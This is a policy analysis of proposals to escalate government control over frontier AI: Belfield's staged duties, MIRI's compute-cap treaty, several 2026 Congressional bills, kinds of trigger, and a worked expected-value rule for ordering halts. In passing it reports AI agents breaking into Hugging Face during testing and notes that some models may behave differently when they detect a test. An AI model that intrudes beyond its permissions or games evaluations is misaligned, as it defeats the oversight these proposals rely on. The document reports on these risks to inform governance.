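A high price can still be a misleading sign of shortage. Fear of future rationing can lead companies to rent or buy early, which raises today's price even if today's users have enough. A few large owners might also hold back capacity to keep the price up. And a public health laboratory may be unable to outbid an advertising company even if its work is worth more to the country. The government could give the laboratory money to bid for chips instead of allocating chips to it. The laboratory would then have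 a reason to rent only what it needed, but officials would still have to judge its claim when deciding how much to give.

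## Proposed stages and triggers for frontier AI

Even with unreliable figures, a government has to decide when to move from requests to orders. It can announce a trigger in advance, a condition that starts the next stage of control. Researchers, AI staff and members of Congress have proposed stages or triggers for frontier AI, mostly to make its development safer or slower. They say much less about how to allocate scarce chips or specialists.

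### Tightening existing duties step by step

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, started from the duties American developers had at the time and proposed making each one stricter:

1. **Training.** Developers notify the government of large training runs, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually need approval before they start.
2. **Security.** They describe how they protect their models, and later have to meet fixed standards for computer, physical and personnel security.
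3. **Data centres.** Operators report large sites, later give auditors anonymised records of use, and may eventually have to admit inspectors.
4. **Release.** Developers share their own test results, then independent bodies run the tests, and regulators may eventually refuse permission to release a model.

Under Belfield's plan, a developer that refused to take part would lose access to the most advanced chips. National regulators would move to the next stage as models became more capable and more dangerous. The plan doesn't define a specific trigger for that move, so two regulators could look at the same model and disagree about whether to make it. Belfield wanted a stable, permanent system, so the plan has no provision for ending it.

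He also proposed three international bodies. An International AI Agency would check national rules. A Secure Chips Agreement would begin with a chip registry and random audits, and eventually deny advanced chips to countries that the agency had not certified. A partnership between the United States, its allies and companies would start with a pilot project and later absorb the remaining frontier projects.

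Belfield expected this to take years or even decades, and he assumed that progress would keep depending on ever more compute. Better algorithms could undermine that assumption. If the compute needed for a given result keeps halving every eight months, a result that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 3 × 10²¹ in ten years, which a single H100 could do in three months. A plan that relies on controlling chips therefore has to work fairly soon, although the trend may well slow down.

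"Soft nationalization" is a forecast of how government control will grow, not a recommendation. Washington would gradually gain influence over private laboratories through measures such as resident officials, development licences, limits on customers and approval of executives, and would take full ownership only as a last resort. The forecast has no fixed order, trigger or end because the government would choose each measure as its security worries grew.

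The events of 2026 fit this account but only weakly confirm it, because almost any new control short of a takeover would fit it too. The government restricted Anthropic's models and lobbied Nvidia's board over its chief executive, and both companies remained privately owned.

### Plans for a halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Member states would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which EU law presumes systemic risk. They would also place any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents under monitoring. Inspectors from a joint technical body could examine the data used in monitored training runs. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement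 a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a similar moratorium and borrowed from treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so smaller clusters could hardly exceed the main limit. But the draft also bans further training of existing models if it uses more than 10²³ operations, a total the same 16 chips could reach in about six months. MIRI included this lower limit because developers have already released the weights of many models. States cannot stop people from using those models, but they might stop people from greatly improving them.

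MIRI would prefer to limit what models can do, but chose to limit computing operations instead because they are easier to define and measure. The restrictions would begin when the treaty took effect, without waiting for an incident. The word "premature" implies that the restrictions should eventually end. States would then have to agree that superintelligence had become safe to build, which is much harder than counting operations.

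The *Pacing the Frontier* statement of July 2026 asks for far less. It urges the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI if that ever becomes necessary. More than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta signed it (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement does not call for a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, and it argues that no company or country can slow down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

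The statement does not specify what should trigger a slowdown or who should start one. This helps explain why so many people could sign it, since they did not have to agree on when to slow down. The request is still sensible, because a government that waited for an emergency before working out how to verify a slowdown would probably be too late.

### Bills before Congress

By the start of December 2026 members of Congress had introduced several bills that would go further:

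| Bill | Trigger | Who decides | What it compels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce secretary | Limits on a model's development, release or internal use |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Certain emergencies | Department of Homeland Security | Slowdown or shutdown |
| American AI Security Act | Planned release of a powerful model | National Security Agency (NSA) | Access for testing, and changes the agency recommends |
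| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | The law taking effect | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | A pause, then licences |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | None | A federal testing centre | Nothing, since taking part is voluntary |

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed procedure. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes how the government could respond:

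1. Independent verifiers, whom the largest developers must hire, have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary.
2. The secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement. It expires after 45 days.
3. A final order requires a written finding and expires after 90 days. The secretary can renew it only with a fresh finding.
4. Each order states what would end it, and the secretary must lift it once the developer meets those conditions or the risk passes.
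5. The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court.

Defying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day. These orders would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That might prevent a repeat of the June letter to Anthropic, though the Commerce Department could argue that it was enforcing ordinary export controls.

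Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to be able to act before a catastrophe was imminent. Under the bill, officials would learn of many smaller problems. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and that three of the four kinds of incident require no actual harm. But if a developer had a worrying series of small incidents, officials could do little until a catastrophe was imminent.

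The Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security broader discretion, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Yet the bill might not have applied to that break-in, which began during a test of an unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others.

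Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA would have 30 days to review a model and could take another 30. If it missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. If five developers each submitted a model every two months, the NSA would have 30 reviews a year. Two or three would be running at any time if each took 30 days, or about five if each took 60. Whether the law could stop a dangerous model would depend on how many qualified testers the agency had.

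The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on models above 10²⁵ operations. The pause would last until a new department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. An administration that wanted a longer pause could extend it by leaving posts empty. Developers could not modify or fine-tune the covered models during the pause, which might stop them from fixing a dangerous flaw. The department would later license development and could order companies to disconnect or disable a system, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

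None of the bills had become law by early December, and any not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse with the current Congress. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican co-author of the FRONTIER Act, hoped for a floor vote in December. His Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, has since reworked the bill to keep stricter state laws and require audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Trahan had released only a summary, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

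The November elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. But Trump's June order rejected mandatory licensing, and overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted.

Other proposals include similar powers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks.

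AI companies disagree about whether the government should be able to block a model's release. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint called for mandatory testing before release but would not let the testers block a model, whereas Anthropic proposed that the government should be able to block or reverse a release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) found that OpenAI's plan relied on measurements that do not exist yet, including one for AI systems that improve themselves. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would start work on measuring self-improvement, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI*.

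### What the plans say about staff

The FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act put duties on companies and do not restrict where their employees may work. *Pacing the Frontier* proposes no controls on staff either. Belfield's personnel security measures are meant to protect models from insiders, and he does not explain how to retain people. MIRI's draft restricts research into better algorithms, which limits what specialists may work on. The superintelligence bill could bar individuals from the AI industry for ten years, but only as a punishment.

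This omission matters most for a halt. If a government stopped a training run, the researchers would still know how to continue it and could move to a country with no such rule. A government that tried to keep them in the country would face the legal and practical problems of wartime labour controls.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Most of these plans decide whom to cover by counting computing operations. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) instead propose covering companies that spend more than a certain amount a year on AI research or compute. They point out that compute thresholds become outdated and that modern AI systems combine several models with other software. A company can also create risks outside any one model, for instance by failing to protect its secrets or to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems.

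Spending appears in a company's accounts, so officials can check it fairly easily. But it is a poor measure of danger, and a small company that finds a much cheaper method could escape regulation when it most needs watching.

The FRONTIER Act combines the two approaches. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations has some duties. Developers that have also spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and have revenue above $50 million must commission annual audits. The revenue test leaves the same gap as New York's. Safe Superintelligence, for example, had no product when investors valued it at $32 billion. An emergency order could still apply to such a laboratory once it started training a large enough model.

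### Objections to compulsion

An official who can suspend a model can use that power against a company he dislikes. In August a federal judge found that the government had wanted to make an example of Anthropic, so this is a realistic worry. The FRONTIER Act's hearings and expiry dates should help, but even a short suspension could do lasting damage. If Dean Ball is right that developers earn back the cost of a model in its first few months on sale, a 45-day suspension could take up half of a three-month period for recovering that cost.

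Compulsion can also strengthen the largest companies. Khan compares audits and tests to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it tries to enter the frontier. She also warns that the companies with the most technical knowledge could influence an agency that keeps revising its standards. Belfield's allied partnership would concentrate power further, because it would eventually absorb its competitors, though he argues that it would be more legitimate than a project run by one state or by big technology companies. But power would be concentrated even without compulsion, since five companies already own most of the world's AI compute.

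Controls can also slow useful work. If a model is good at finding software flaws, a 30-day review delays the people who would use it to fix them. Industry estimates of the total cost are not much help. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, calculated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but nearly all of this is extra tax revenue it expects from faster AI adoption.

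### Five kinds of trigger

Governments could use five kinds of evidence to decide when to escalate:

| Trigger | Clarity | Ease of manipulation | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability result | Low until experts agree on tests | High if developers test themselves | Weeks or months before release |
| Incident | Good if the definition is exact | Moderate | Little, except after a near miss |
| Failed voluntary compliance | Good if there is a deadline | Moderate | Often months |
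| Measured shortage | Low | High | Often months |
| War | High for an invasion, lower for a blockade | Low for companies | Possibly none |

*Capability results* are attractive triggers because they can give warning before anyone is hurt. But a developer can choose easy tests or stop testing early, and some models may behave differently when they detect a test. A review before release also comes too late if the developer is already using a dangerous model internally.

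Triggers based on *incidents* are harder to dispute. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face break-in led OpenAI to pause training and its chief executive, Sam Altman, to say that the industry might have to pace AI development. However, a company can still report an incident late or describe it as part of a test. Incident triggers also work best if small failures precede large ones, which nobody can guarantee.

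In the 2021 chip survey, the government threatened to make compliance mandatory if *voluntary compliance failed*. Missing a deadline in the White House accord could also trigger mandatory controls, but a company could meet the deadlines by hiring a weak auditor, and missing one does not prove that a model is dangerous.

*Measured shortage* is a suitable trigger for a government that wants to allocate chips, but it is of little use in the halt proposals. Buyers can inflate the measure by ordering more chips than they need. Long delivery times give officials some warning, though, so they could start with compulsory reporting and check the claims before allocating any chips.

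*War* would justify the strongest measures, but a government that waited for it might have to allocate whatever chips were already in the country without a register of who held them. Companies could not easily fake a war, although a government could exaggerate a threat to gain new powers.

### An illustrative rule for escalating

A simple calculation can show how strong the evidence should be before a government escalates. The figures here are only an illustration. Let *C* be the cost of imposing a control that turns out to be needless, *B* the net benefit of one that is needed, and *p* the probability that it is needed. The expected gain from acting is *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*, which is positive when

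*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

If a needless halt would cost $10 billion and a needed one would bring a net benefit of $30 billion, the government should order a halt when the probability that it is needed exceeds 25%. A needless reporting duty might cost $50 million and a needed one might bring $5 billion, so a probability of 1% would be enough. The rule therefore favours introducing a reporting duty well before ordering a halt.

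Officials also need to know how far to trust an alarm. Suppose a halt is needed in 10% of cases, and a test detects 90% of them. In 1,000 cases, 100 are real and the test catches 90. The number of false alarms makes a large difference:

| False alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 50% | 90 | 450 | About 17% |

With a threshold of 25%, the government should halt development after an alarm from the better test but not after one from the worse test. After an alarm from the worse test, it could run the better one, and a second alarm would raise the probability from 17% to about 64%. This assumes that the two tests make independent mistakes. If both relied on the same data from the developer, the second alarm would raise the probability much less.

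The rule leaves out the value of waiting. If there is a 50% chance that the danger is real, an immediate halt has an expected gain of $10 billion. If a conclusive test would soon be ready, and a real danger would do no harm in the meantime, waiting for the test would be worth $15 billion. Waiting is therefore better as long as a real danger has less than a one-in-three chance of doing harm before the test is ready.

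Irreversible harm is harder to include. If *B*, the benefit of a needed halt, were $990 billion, the threshold would fall to 1%. If the danger were human extinction, people could choose a *B* large enough to justify almost any control on almost no evidence. But a control that permanently gave a few officials power over AI might be irreversible too, so *C* could also be enormous.

The rule also treats the test's quality as fixed, but developers may test less thoroughly if they know that an alarm will shut them down. If this cut the better test's detection rate from 90% to 45%, only a third of alarms would be correct, and the test would miss 55 of the 100 real dangers.
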